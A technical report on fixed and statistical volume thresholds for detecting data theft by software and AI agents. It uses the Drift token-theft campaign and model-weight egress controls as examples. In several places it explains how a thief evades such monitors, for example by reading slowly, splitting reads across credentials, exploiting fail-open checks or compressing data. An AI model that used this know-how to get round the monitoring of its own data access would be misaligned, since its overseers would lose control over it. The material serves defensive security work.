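# Fixed and statistical thresholds for blocking unusual data downloads and query volumes by software agents

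## What is counted, and what a threshold decides

A volume threshold is a rule that triggers a response when a program reads more than a set amount of data. Organisations use such rules as a second defence against data theft, behind access rights. Access rights determine which records a program may read, but usually not how many it may read in an hour, and a thief with a working credential can read everything its owner can.

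Software agents here are scripts, service integrations (programs that connect one company's system to another's) and AI agents that read data under their own credentials or ones a person has delegated to them. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at NIST, the US standards institute, ask how an organisation can give an agent only the rights it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. If the organisation grants broad rights, the amount of data the agent reads is one of the few remaining signs that can point to a problem.

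*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an August 2025 campaign in which an attacker obtained the access tokens of Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer records at Salesforce. An access token is a string that a program presents in place of a password. The attacker used the tokens to export large volumes of data from numerous companies. This required no flaw in Salesforce's core platform, because the tokens were valid and the integration had the right to read the records.

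In this report, volume is the amount an agent takes in a set period, called the window. The baseline is the record of past volumes used to work out what is normal for the agent. Exfiltration is the unauthorised removal of data from a system. A batch job is a legitimate task that reads a large amount at once, such as a backup, an export or a month-end report.

A threshold can cause a false block, which stops legitimate work, or a missed theft, which is exfiltration that never pushes the volume over the threshold. Lowering the threshold causes more false blocks and fewer missed thefts, and raising it does the reverse. Legitimate work often involves larger volumes than theft. If a backup reads more in an hour than a patient thief takes in a week, no single threshold on hourly volume can allow the backup and stop the thief.

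### Unit, key and window

Setting a threshold requires choosing what to count (the unit), whose activity to add together (the key) and over what period (the window). *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (2025), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, defines these choices as parameters for limiting traffic to web servers. It gives a quota policy a size, a quota unit, a partition key and a time window. The default unit is the request. One sample policy allows 100 requests in 60 seconds and 1,000 in a day.

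Queries and requests are easy to count, and NIST's control on data mining, which CSF Tools' *AC-23* reproduces, includes limits on the number and frequency of queries. But one query can return a single row or an entire table. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), a victim of the Drift campaign, published a timeline that illustrates the problem. The thief first logged in on 12 August with the integration's stolen credential and spent the next two days learning how the support database was laid out. On 14 August the thief also queried the interface for its usage limits, and on 16 August for the number of support cases. On 17 August the thief ran one bulk export job, which copied the text of the cases in three minutes and 22 seconds. A rule that counted export jobs would have counted only one, while a rule that counted rows could have taken the size of the table into account.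 Salesforce and Drift's owner, Salesloft, told Cloudflare of the theft on 23 August.

Salesforce's *Forensic Behavioral Analysis* shows the same effect on a small scale in the log of an invented employee who is about to leave for another company. Her account makes fewer requests at 14:31 than at 04:30 (ten compared with eleven), but they return far more rows (2,272 compared with 111).

Database security researchers had noticed the weakness well before this. Mathew, Petropoulos and colleagues (2010) argued that the data a user accesses is a much better guide to their intent than the wording of their query. The Purdue thesis *Anomaly Detection Techniques for the Protection of Database Systems Against Insider Threats* also criticizes earlier detectors for being unable to detect growth in the amount of data that queries retrieved.

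Rows are a better unit for measuring theft, but rows scanned can differ from rows returned. A query that counts support cases may scan the whole table and return one number. Rows also vary in size, from a postcode to ten pages of correspondence. Counting bytes corrects for size but doesn't measure value. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text, and strings that short take up almost no space. Counting distinct records clearly separates an agent that reads the same 500 records twenty times each from one that copies a table of 10,000 records. Both read 10,000 rows, but the first reads only 500 distinct records. This count requires remembering which records each agent has already read.

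Some proposals combine several units because each one misses something. For an AI agent that can only read, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* suggests a maximum of 100,000 queries an hour and an alert when a single session reads more than 50,000 customer records. The query limit alone would do little against bulk copying. Larsen and colleagues reproduce one of the Drift attacker's queries, for up to 10,000 cases at a time, and 100,000 queries of that size could return a billion rows within the hour. The alert on records covers this case but leaves a smaller gap, because the count restarts when the agent starts a new session.

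The choice of key raises the same kind of problem. If the key is the agent, each agent has its own count, and a thief with the credentials of ten agents can spread the theft over ten counts. If the key is the whole organisation, those ten counts merge with all the others, so in an organisation with a hundred similar agents, one agent that doubles its reading adds only one per cent to the total. A count per table reveals a sweep through the customer list whichever agents carry it out, but it doesn't show which agents are responsible. IETF's *RateLimit header fields for HTTP* (2026) notes that web servers often count per user, per network address or per region. The network address would have been a bad key at Cloudflare, because the thief did the reconnaissance from one address and the export from another, so the count would have restarted at zero on the morning of the theft.

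A system can track activity by several keys at once. NIDES, an early intrusion detector from the research institute SRI, learned what was normal for users, groups, remote machines and the system as a whole. SecureAuth's *Anomaly detection* describes a current product that scores people and agent instances separately, with different thresholds because agents read more. When both scores come from the same activity, the product drops the second alarm. Tracking of this kind depends on logs that show which agent did what. If five scripts share one credential, their activity can be counted per credential but not per script. Booth and colleagues propose a project that includes tying each action to the identity of the program that took it.

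A separate baseline for each agent is also useful, even where the response is the same for all. AWS points out in *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* that an agent that writes code and one that looks up documents have very different normal patterns. A generic threshold gives false alarms for one agent or misses trouble in another.

The length of the window affects which thefts stand out. The Cloudflare export took place within four minutes and would stand out in any hourly count of rows, but a theft of the same size spread over a month would not. A long window adds the small downloads together, but the total is complete only at the end of the window, when much of the data may be gone. The sample policy from the IETF combines a short window with a long one partly for this reason. Under the per-minute limit alone, a client making 100 requests a minute could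 make 144,000 in a day, but the daily quota stops it at 1,000. If the count resets on the hour, an agent can read a full hourly allowance at 02:59 and another at 03:00. A sliding window, which always covers the last sixty minutes, prevents this.

### Alert, slowdown and block

Crossing a threshold can have three consequences. An alert notifies a person that something looks unusual and leaves the agent running. Throttling lets the agent continue at a lower rate. A block stops the agent from reading any more data until somebody restores access.

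A false alert does little harm, but an alert's usefulness depends on how quickly the system computes it and a person reads it. Salesforce warns that some of its statistical anomaly alerts can take hours to appear, because the system must first collect the logs and compare them with each account's history. It recommends rules based on known patterns for customers who want to block in real time. An alert that takes hours can't stop an export that finishes in three minutes and can help only with the cleanup.

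Web servers commonly slow clients down by publishing a quota, so that programs can space out their requests, and by refusing requests over the quota until the next time window. This delays theft, but it delays legitimate exports equally. At a limit of 10,000 rows an hour, copying 300,000 rows takes thirty hours in either case.

AWS advises that the system save an agent's memory and open sessions for investigators and then withdraw its permissions, because an agent that is stopped but keeps its credentials can start up again with the same rights. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* describes a security framework that suspends an agent as soon as it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm, on the reasoning that a warning may make an employee reconsider but won't make an agent do so. However, automatic blocking means that every false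 alarm wrongly stops an agent, and the harm depends on what the agent was doing.

### Average, standard deviation and the bell curve

A fixed limit is a number someone picks, with no statistics needed. A statistical threshold is calculated from the average volume in the baseline and a measure of how far volumes usually stray from that average.

Suppose an agent reads 7,000, 9,000, 10,000, 11,000 and 13,000 rows in five successive hours. The average is 10,000, and the hours differ from it by 3,000, 1,000, 0, 1,000 and 3,000 rows. The squares of these differences average 4,000,000, and the standard deviation (SD) is the square root of that average, 2,000 rows. (When the five hours are a sample from a longer history, statisticians divide the sum of the squares by four instead of five, but the difference is negligible over a long baseline.) The SD is small if the agent reads about the same number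 of rows every hour, and large if high and low hours are both common.

The SD also gives a common scale for agents of different sizes. One can express any volume as a number of SDs above or below the average:

z = (volume − average) / SD

In Salesforce's example, an employee who reads an average of 99 rows a day, with a standard deviation of 36.44, reads 4,151 on the day of the theft. That is a z-score of about 111. For the agent above, an hour of 13,000 rows gives a z-score of only 1.5.

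How unusual a given z is depends on the shape of the distribution. The usual assumption is a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which values cluster symmetrically around the average and quickly become rare on either side. About 68 per cent of values lie within one SD of the average, about 95 per cent within two and about 99.7 per cent within three. Real volumes may not follow this curve. They cannot fall below zero but can be very large, and an agent with a daily export has two typical volumes, one for the export and one for the rest of the day, whereas a bell curve has a single peak.

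### The running example

The following sections compare the rules using one example agent, a service integration. Unless stated otherwise, the unit is rows returned, the key is the agent and the window is one hour. The agent reads an average of 10,000 rows in an ordinary hour, with an SD of 2,000. It runs a batch job at 02:00 every night, and in that hour it reads an average of 300,000 rows in total, with an SD of 15,000. This pattern is realistic, since Salesforce describes integration accounts as having a steady stream of activity around the clock, often with predictable spikes.

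| | Average rows in the hour | SD | Average with a thief present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 23 ordinary hours | 10,000 | 2,000 | 11,000 |
| The hour from 02:00 | 300,000 | 15,000 | 301,000 |

The example treats the hours as independent, so a high volume in one hour makes a high volume in the next neither more nor less likely. This simplification keeps the arithmetic short. The hourly averages add up, while the SD of the total grows only with the square root of the number of hours. Four ordinary hours together have an average of 40,000 rows and an SD of 4,000, not 8,000. In practice, a busy morning tends to stay busy, a job that fails at 02:00 may run again at 03:00, and weekends and ends of quarters shift whole days up or down. If busy hours tend to follow busy hours, the true SD of the total is larger than 4,000.

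Each rule is tested on two cases. The first is whether it stops the nightly job when the job legitimately reads its usual 300,000 rows. In the second, a thief has the agent's credential and takes 1,000 extra rows every hour while the agent goes on working as usual. The extra rows amount to only half an SD in an ordinary hour, but they add up to 24,000 a day and 720,000 in thirty days, more than two nightly jobs combined. This case tests whether the rule ever reacts and, if it does, how many rows the thief has taken by then.

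## Fixed limits and the rule of twice normal

Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, an early general design for software that detects break-ins from activity logs, includes a simple test she called the operational model. The system counts something and reports an abnormality if the count exceeds a fixed limit. The test doesn't use earlier counts, although Denning presumed that whoever set the limit would have looked at some.

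Denning thought the operational model best suited to measures where experience had already linked certain values to intrusions. Her example was password failures, where more than ten, say, in a short time suggest an attempted break-in. A fixed limit works well here because honest users rarely fail ten times in a row, whatever their job. But reading 100,000 rows in an hour may be normal for one agent and disastrous for another. For the number of records read, Denning proposed a comparison with the average and standard deviation of past values. A fixed limit on volume therefore applies the operational model outside the cases she thought it suited best. It can still be a reasonable choice, but somebody has to find the right number for each agent.

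### Caps, multiples and allowances

An absolute cap limits an agent to a set number of rows per time window, such as 20,000 an hour. Whoever sets the cap bases it on how much data the agent's task requires or how much the organisation could tolerate losing. The count resets at the start of each window.

A multiple-of-normal rule sets the limit at some multiple of an average, most simply two. In the fixed form, someone measures the average once, over a few reference weeks, and it stays the same until someone measures it again. The rule is then an absolute cap calculated from that average. Systems that keep relearning the average have their own weakness, which a later section covers.

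Normal use can be measured wrongly, though. The example agent reads 10,000 rows in an ordinary hour, so twice normal is 20,000. But averaged over the whole day, including the nightly job, it reads 530,000 / 24, or about 22,083 rows an hour, so twice normal is about 44,167. If the thief was already taking 1,000 rows an hour during the reference weeks, the average for an ordinary hour becomes 11,000 and the limit 22,000.

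A total allowance doesn't refill. Once the agent has read a set number of rows, it stops until a person grants it more. This works well for a task with an end. If an AI agent has 200 contracts to summarise, an allowance of 250 limits the loss to 250 contracts, however long the thief has access. It works badly for an integration that runs for years. The example agent reads 530,000 rows a day, so an allowance of 16 million lasts 30.2 days. With the thief present it lasts 28.9 days, and the thief has taken about 693,000 rows by then. An administrator who notices that the allowance ran out a day early might investigate, but could just as easily grant another 16 million.

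| Limit for the example agent | Nightly job of 300,000 rows | Thief taking 1,000 rows an hour | Most that the credential can read in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 an hour (twice an ordinary hour) | Stops it | Practically never reacts | 480,000 |
| 44,167 an hour (twice the all-day average) | Stops it | Never reacts | 1,060,000 |
| 600,000 an hour (twice the 02:00 hour) | Lets it through | Never reacts | 14,400,000 |
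| 16 million in total | Lets it through | Runs out 1.3 days early | 16,000,000, then nothing |

Two of the three hourly limits would restrain a thief taking data in bulk, but they also stop the backup every night. The third allows the backup but would let a thief read 14.4 million rows in a day.

### How a token bucket enforces a rate

A sliding window avoids the double allowance around an hourly reset, but an exact one has to remember when each recent read took place. The token bucket, a method that engineers have long used to control traffic on networks, needs only two stored values per agent: a count of tokens and the time of the last update. A token here is permission to read one row, not an access token. The method works as follows:

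1. The bucket starts full, with C tokens.
2. The system adds r tokens per hour. Once the bucket holds C tokens, it discards any further ones.
3. When the agent asks for n rows, the system checks whether the bucket holds at least n tokens. If it does, the system removes n tokens and allows the read.
4. If the bucket holds fewer than n, the system leaves the tokens where they are and either refuses the request or holds it until enough have accumulated.

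The refill rate r sets the long-run average, and the capacity C sets the largest burst. In any period of T hours, the agent can read at most C + r × T rows, which is a full bucket plus what is added during that period.

Arcjet's *How to Stop AI Agents Accessing Data They Should Not*, a security vendor's guide, includes sample code that applies this to an AI agent's reads of customer data. The bucket holds at most 60 tokens and gains 20 a minute, and each read uses one token per row requested. Arcjet's example of a read that access rights alone would not prevent is a request for 40,000 rows to answer a single support question. The system would refuse that request however long the agent waited, because it needs more tokens than the bucket can hold. The agent could still get all the rows by requesting 60 or fewer at a time, but this would take about 33 hours. A support agent that looks up one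 customer at a time would rarely reach the limit.

A bucket can also handle the example agent's nightly job, whereas any hourly cap high enough for the job would also allow very large thefts. Suppose the bucket holds 345,000 tokens (the job's average plus three SDs) and gains 25,000 an hour. The job starts at 02:00 with a full bucket, uses 300,000 tokens, and leaves about 70,000 at 03:00, including that hour's refill. The agent uses 10,000 tokens in an ordinary hour, so the bucket then gains a net 15,000 an hour and is full again by about 21:30. Anyone using the credential can read at most 945,000 rows in the first 24 hours and 600,000 in each day after that, compared with 14.4 million a day under the cap of 600,000 an hour.

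A thief who empties this bucket in the afternoon also leaves too few tokens for the 02:00 backup, and people tend to notice a failed backup. The thief in the running example takes too little to cause this. An extra 1,000 rows an hour only slows the refill from 15,000 tokens an hour to 14,000, so the bucket is still full before the next job. The limit can also block legitimate work. If the backup fails halfway and restarts at 03:00, there may not be enough tokens for the second attempt.

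### What "twice normal" assumes

The phrase "twice the normal volume" sounds like a statement about how unusual an hour is, but it contains no information about how much the agent's volume varies. The z-score supplies that. A limit of m times the average lies this many SDs above the average:

z = (m × average − average) / SD = (m − 1) × average / SD

With m = 2, the limit for the example agent's ordinary hours is 10,000 / 2,000, or 5 SDs, above the average. If volumes follow a bell curve, legitimate activity exceeds this limit about once in 3.5 million hours, or once in 400 years. For the 02:00 hour taken by itself, the limit is 300,000 / 15,000, or 20 SDs, above the average, so a thief could add nearly 300,000 rows to the backup without exceeding it. For an agent whose SD equals its average, the limit is 1 SD above the average.

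It is not unusual for the SD to be as large as the average, for instance when most hours are quiet and a few are very busy. If volume follows an exponential distribution, a common one with this shape, it exceeds twice the average in 13.5 per cent of hours, which means about three false blocks a day. The same multiple is therefore useless for one agent because it triggers constantly, and nearly useless for another because a thief can double the volume before the rule blocks anything.

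Query counts show the effect clearly, because for them one can often estimate the spread from the average alone. If queries arrive at random, independently of one another and at a steady average rate, the number in an hour follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ queries an hour, the probability of exactly k queries is

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

and the SD is the square root of λ. Twice the average then lies √λ SDs above the average, so the rule becomes more lenient as the agent gets busier. At an average of 4 queries an hour, adding up P(0) to P(8) gives 97.9 per cent, which leaves about 2.1 per cent of hours with more than 8.

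| Average queries an hour | Limit | SDs above average | Honest hours over the limit | One false block every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 8.0% | 12 hours |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 2.1% | 2 days |
| 10 | 20 | 3.2 | 0.16% | 26 days |
| 25 | 50 | 5 | 0.0003% | 34 years |
| 100 | 200 | 10 | practically none | never in practice |

If an organisation applies the twice-normal rule to all its agents, nearly all the false blocks will fall on the quiet ones. The rule is loosest for busy agents, which is a problem if they could leak the most data. An agent that averages 100 queries an hour can make 50 extra queries every hour with little chance of exceeding its limit of 200.

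Real agents are less regular than this. An AI agent may run a series of queries to answer one question from a user, so its queries come in clumps. Suppose the agent with 100 queries an hour handles an average of 4 tasks an hour, and each task takes 25 queries. It then exceeds 200 queries only when it handles more than 8 tasks, which happens in 2.1 per cent of hours. The rule fires just as often for an agent that averages 4 separate queries an hour. How often it fires depends on the number of independent decisions that produce the queries, which can't be worked out from the average volume alone.

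The right multiple depends on the spread, so no authority could derive a single one for all agents. AC-23, the control on data mining in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for information systems, doesn't recommend a number. It requires an organisation to detect and protect against unauthorised data mining, but lets the organisation choose the techniques and the data stores they cover. The accompanying discussion suggests limiting the number and frequency of queries, restricting the types of answers that a database gives, using encryption or added noise to protect individual records, and notifying staff of atypical queries, but it doesn't specify a cap, multiple or window.

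AC-23 is also optional in practice. CSF Tools lists it in none of NIST's baselines, which are starting sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. An organisation could therefore follow the high baseline exactly and still have no limit on data volume.

More specific guidance for agents may come from the overlays that NIST is preparing, which adapt the catalogue's controls to particular kinds of AI system. But the project page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, last updated on 20 October 2026, still lists the overlays for single agents and for groups of agents as proposed. The only outline available for download covers predictive AI. Anyone who sets a limit at twice normal has to justify the number from the agent's own history, so it would be easier to use the standard deviation directly.

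### The case for a fixed number

Fixed limits still have advantages over more sophisticated thresholds, and the most practical is predictability. A developer who knows that the cap is 20,000 rows an hour can tell in advance that an export of 15,000 will go through if the agent does nothing else that hour, and can split an export of 60,000 into portions. If the threshold changes with the agent's behaviour, the same export may succeed on Monday and fail on Thursday, and the developer may have trouble finding out why.

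A fixed limit is also easy to audit. An auditor can read the number in a configuration file, see who last changed it, and check in the logs that the system refused every request above it. To check a learned threshold for a given hour in the past, the auditor needs the data and the version of the program that the system used to compute it.

It works from the first day, too. A new agent has no record of past volumes, so there is nothing from which to compute an average, let alone a spread. This matters for AI agents that an organisation creates for one task and deletes the same afternoon. They may never build up a history worth using, but somebody can still say that a given task shouldn't need more than 500 records. (This applies to caps and allowances. A multiple-of-normal rule needs its average first.)

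An attacker who obtains an agent's credential cannot shift a fixed limit through what they read. A limit of 20,000 rows on the day of the theft is still 20,000 a month later, unless the attacker also gains the right to change the configuration.

A fixed limit also causes false alarms when legitimate work grows. Suppose the example agent's volume rises by five per cent a month because the company gains customers, while the SD stays at 2,000. After ten months an ordinary hour averages about 16,300 rows. The limit of 20,000 is now less than two SDs away, and the agent crosses it about five times a week during legitimate work. Somebody then has to raise the limit. An organisation with a thousand agents has a thousand such limits to maintain, and its staff will be tempted to set them all high and never review them, because a high limit causes no complaints.

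### The maximum loss

The strongest argument for a fixed limit is that it gives a guarantee, which can be worked out without any statistics. Suppose the limit is L rows an hour and a thief holds the credential for T hours. In each hour, the agent and the thief together can read no more than L rows. Over the whole period they can read no more than

maximum loss = L × T

If the cap resets on the clock, the maximum may be higher by one hourly limit, L, because the theft can include incomplete hours at its start and end. A token bucket with capacity C and refill rate r allows at most C + r × T rows in time T. If the agent keeps working during the theft, the rows it reads for its own work count toward the same limit. For example, if the limit is 20,000 rows and the agent reads its usual 10,000, the thief can take about 10,000.

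A fixed limit's guarantee doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution or on an accurate estimate of normal use. It holds even against a thief who knows the limit and reads just below it, a case covered in a later section. NIST gives a similar reason for limiting queries in its discussion of AC-23, which is that limits increase the "work factor", the effort needed to find out what a database contains.

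How useful the guarantee is depends on T, which lasts until somebody notices the theft and withdraws the credential. At Cloudflare, eleven days passed between the thief's first login with the stolen credential and the day Salesforce and Salesloft notified the company. If a thief held the example agent's credential for eleven days, a limit of 20,000 rows an hour would allow a loss of up to 5.28 million rows, an upper bound too high to reassure most companies.

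If the company could accept losing 100,000 rows over the same eleven days, the formula would give a limit of about 379 rows an hour. But the agent needs 10,000 rows an hour for its ordinary work, so even the lowest workable limit allows a loss of 2.64 million rows. The company can reduce that maximum only by noticing thefts sooner or by giving the agent less to read.

Several things can also break the guarantee itself:

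- **The limit has to stop the read.** An alert that arrives after the data has left puts no ceiling on the loss. The system should also check the size of a read before allowing it, as Arcjet's sample does by charging for the rows requested. If it counts rows only afterwards, the last query can overshoot the limit by any amount.
- **The count has to cover every route.** A thief with ten credentials, each with its own limit, can take ten times as much. Arcjet warns that the identity used for the check must come from the authenticated session and never from a value the AI model supplies. Otherwise an agent could present itself as somebody else and, where each user has a separate bucket, start on a full one.
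- **The limit has to survive a fault.** A direct call to Arcjet's checking function "fails open", meaning that if the check itself breaks down, the answer is to allow the read. The sample code adds a line that stops the agent in that case. A developer who leaves the line out has a limit that disappears during an outage.

Failing closed also stops legitimate agents when the checking service has a fault. An organisation that wants a guarantee has to accept this.

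### Limits on a very large object

The guarantee is much more useful when the data worth stealing is far larger than any legitimate transfer. Dividing the size of the protected data by the limit gives the minimum time a thief needs to copy all of it. At 20,000 rows an hour, copying a table of 2 million rows takes 100 hours, and copying a table of 100 million takes almost seven months.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes security measures that the AI company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4 to protect model weights, the trained numerical parameters that make up an AI model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model on their own machines, beyond the reach of the developer's safeguards. The measures include "egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the secure computing environments where the weights are stored. These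 controls therefore measure the amount of data sent over the network, regardless of which program sends it or what it contains.

Anthropic reasons that because a model's combined weights are very large, a fixed limit on outgoing traffic makes them slow to steal, which gives more time to detect the theft. It expects the limits to become low enough over time that a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected, even after compromising much of the rest of its systems. Security systems can also block traffic that looks unusual.

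How long a fixed limit delays a theft depends on the size of the data. If the limit were one gigabyte an hour, copying one terabyte of model weights would take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, but copying 300,000 customer records of one kilobyte each would take 18 minutes. A thief who copies a tenth of a customer table can still use those records, whereas a tenth of a model's weights is probably of little use. A customer-data integration also has to export data to do its job, so its limit must leave room for that, while the weights seldom need to leave the secure environment.

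A thief who compresses the weights to a quarter of their size can send them out in a quarter of the time, and one who carries them out on a physical device bypasses the bandwidth controls. Anthropic also requires employees to get a second person's approval for access to the weights, and that access expires automatically. The overall security standard is not meant to withstand state attackers who single out the company, or sophisticated insiders.

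There is also little evidence yet of how well the controls work. In May 2025 Anthropic described them as preliminary and more experimental than its other measures, most of which follow established practice. It gave no figures for the limits or the size of the weights, so an outsider cannot calculate how long a theft would take. It reported only an indirect benefit. To restrict outgoing data, the company first had to find out what was leaving its internal systems and why, and this improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions. Anthropic added that it may eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

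## Statistical thresholds learned from past behaviour

Denning called her test for the number of records read the mean and standard deviation model. The system keeps track of the average and SD of an agent's past volumes, and treats a new volume as abnormal if it lies more than d SDs from the average. Theft shows up as high volumes, so only the upper limit matters here:

threshold = average + d × SD

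The administrator chooses d. In the example agent's ordinary hours, d = 3 puts the threshold at 10,000 + 3 × 2,000, or 16,000 rows, and d = 4 puts it at 18,000. The system can calculate the mean and standard deviation from the number of hours, the sum of the volumes and the sum of their squares, so it doesn't have to store each hour's volume. Denning advised counting hours without activity as zeros, since leaving them out biases the result.

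She claimed two advantages over fixed limits. Nobody needs to know in advance what is normal, because the system learns and refines this from the agent's activity. What counts as normal can also differ widely between users. In the previous section, the twice-normal rule was too strict for an agent averaging 1 query an hour and too lenient for one averaging 100. With d = 3, their limits become 4 and 130 queries an hour. The quiet agent exceeds its limit in only 0.4 per cent of hours of honest activity, and the busy one can make about 30 queries above its average instead of 100.

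In the running example, a threshold of 16,000 rows still stops the nightly job, which needs its own baseline (covered in the next section). With the thief present, ordinary hours average 11,000 rows and exceed the threshold 0.6 per cent of the time, about once a week. The thief has typically taken some 170,000 rows by the first alarm, which looks just like the alarms that legitimate work causes.

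### False alarms and the shape of the distribution

Denning used Chebyshev's inequality to estimate how often honest work would exceed the limit. For any distribution that has an SD, at most 1/d² of values lie more than d SDs from the average. For d = 4, that is one in 16, or 6.25 per cent. If only high values count, the maximum is slightly lower, at 1 / (1 + d²), or 5.9 per cent.

Some agents reach this maximum. If an agent reads 1,000 rows in 16 hours out of 17 and 50,000 rows in the other, the busy hour is exactly 4 SDs above the average. But for most agents the guarantee is too weak to be useful, since it allows false alarms in up to 5.9 per cent of hours, or 1.4 a day from a single agent. Lowering the guaranteed maximum to 0.135 per cent requires a d of about 27, which gives the earlier example agent a threshold above 64,000 rows.

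If an agent's hourly volumes follow a bell curve, a threshold set 3 standard deviations above the mean is exceeded in one hour out of 741, which causes a false alarm about every 31 days. An organisation with 1,000 such agents would get about 32 false alarms a day.

The table shows the daily false alarms from 1,000 agents for several values of d. The middle column uses the exponential distribution from the previous section.

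| d | Bell curve | Exponential distribution | Maximum for any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 440 | 2,400 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 162 | 1,412 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 59 | 923 |

Raising d from 3 to 5 practically eliminates false alarms on a bell curve but still leaves 59 a day on the exponential distribution. An administrator who picks d from a bell-curve table can therefore be wrong about the number of false alarms by a factor of thousands. Even Chebyshev's maximum holds only for the true average and SD, which the system has to estimate, and only while the agent's behaviour stays the same.

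### Long tails, bursts and busy spells

The activity of AI agents can be far from a bell curve. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) counted the turns that AI agents took to finish benchmark tasks. A turn is one round of calling tools and reading the results. On data-analytics tasks, the open model Gemma 4 averaged 108.8 turns with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The standard deviation was 178.7, and the longest run took 786 turns. A bell curve with that average and standard deviation would put more than a quarter of the tasks below zero turns.

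Queries also arrive in bursts. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3 model work on 22 tasks that required combining data from two databases, and it made an average of 12.67 database queries per run. Suppose an agent handles an average of 8 such tasks an hour, arriving at random, and each takes 12.67 queries. It makes about 101 queries an hour on average. If these arrived independently, the SD would be about 10, but because they arrive in groups of 12.67, it is √12.67 times as large, or about 36. Even with the correct SD, the agent exceeds a threshold three SDs above the mean (101 + 3 × 36 queries) whenever it handles 17 or more tasks in an hour. This happens in 0.37 per cent of hours, nearly three times the rate a bell curve predicts.

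Busy hours also tend to follow one another. The running example treats hours as independent, which gives a 3-SD threshold of 52,000 rows for four ordinary hours. If every pair of those hours instead has a correlation of 0.5 (where 0 means no connection and 1 means that they rise and fall together), the SD of the total rises from 4,000 to about 6,300 rows. The agent then exceeds 52,000 rows in 2.9 per cent of four-hour windows instead of 0.135 per cent. Measuring the SD of the four-hour totals directly avoids this error, but it doesn't stop the alarms from clustering, and a baseline from one quiet fortnight can still underestimate how busy the agent gets in other fortnights.

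### Logarithms

If an agent's volumes vary by factors rather than by fixed amounts, their logarithms may come much closer to a bell curve. The system takes the logarithm of each past volume, computes the average and SD of these logarithms, and converts the result back into rows:

threshold = 10^(average of logs + d × SD of logs)

An agent might read 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 rows in five separate hours. Without logarithms, the average is 6,200 rows and the SD is about 5,455, so a threshold 3 SDs above the average is about 22,600 rows. If the agent's hourly volume doubles again to 32,000 rows on an ordinary busy day, it will cause a false alarm. With logarithms, the average corresponds to 4,000 rows and each SD to a factor of about 2.7, which puts the threshold at about 75,700 rows. However, a thief can then take more than three times as much in an hour without triggering an alarm.

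Zero has no logarithm, so systems commonly add one to each volume first. This can make the threshold far too high for an agent that is often idle. If an agent alternates between reading nothing one hour and 10,000 rows the next, the logarithms are 0 and 4, their average and SD are both 2, and the threshold with d = 3 is 10^8, or 100 million rows. Without logarithms it would be 20,000. Such an agent has two typical volumes, so it is better to estimate how often it is active separately from how much it reads when active.

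### Median and median absolute deviation

A single huge export can distort both the average and the SD. The median, the middle value when all volumes are in order, hardly moves. To measure spread in the same way, the system works out how far each volume lies from the median and takes the median of those distances, the median absolute deviation (MAD). On a bell curve the SD is 1.4826 times the MAD, so the threshold becomes

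threshold = median + d × 1.4826 × MAD

The five hours from the first section, with 7,000, 9,000, 10,000, 11,000 and 13,000 rows, have a median of 10,000 and a MAD of 1,000. With d = 3, the threshold is about 14,400 rows. If the last hour instead has an export of 300,000 rows, the average rises to 67,400 and the SD to about 116,300, so the ordinary formula gives a threshold of over 416,000 rows, higher than the export itself. The median and MAD don't change, so the threshold based on them stays at about 14,400 rows.

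If the baseline includes the hour being tested, no hourly volume among n hours can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations (SDs) above the average. With five hours the maximum is 2 SDs, so a threshold of 3 SDs could never trigger a block, however much data a thief took. The average and SD should therefore be computed only from earlier hours.

The median absolute deviation (MAD) fails on very regular agents. If a script reads exactly 500 rows in more than half of its hours, the MAD is zero and a single extra row sets off an alarm. Administrators can prevent this by setting a minimum for the spread, say 5 per cent of the median, but they have to choose that fixed percentage themselves. The factor 1.4826, which converts the MAD to a standard deviation, assumes a bell curve, so the method limits the effect of a few odd hours on the estimate but does not correct for a long tail.

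### High percentiles

A percentile rule makes no assumption about shape at all. The system sorts the n past volumes and uses the kth largest as the threshold. If the hours are interchangeable, meaning that there is no trend and the order doesn't matter, then the chance that the next hour exceeds it is at most

k / (n + 1)

Thirty days contain 720 hours. If the threshold is the largest hourly value from that period, honest work has a 1 in 721 chance of exceeding it in any given hour, which is about once a month. A threshold of 3 SDs above the mean gives nearly the same rate on a bell curve, but the largest value gives this rate for the exponential distribution too. A single export can greatly raise the largest value, so an administrator may prefer the fifth largest and accept a false alarm about every six days.

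The rule needs a lot of history, however. A rate of one false alarm per agent per year requires at least a year of hourly records, and 1,000 agents would still produce nearly three false alarms a day at that rate. The threshold also cannot exceed the largest volume on record, even if the agent is likely to exceed that volume one day.

### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory estimates how often volumes will exceed levels that the agent has rarely or never reached. The system picks a high level u and looks only at the hours above it. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which these hours exceed u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. This has a scale σ, which reflects the typical size of the excess, and a shape γ, which is larger when very large excesses are more common. If N of n past hours exceeded u, then honest work exceeds the following threshold with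 probability q:

threshold = u + (σ / γ) × ((q × n / N)^(−γ) − 1)

When γ is zero, the formula becomes

threshold = u + σ × ln(N / (q × n))

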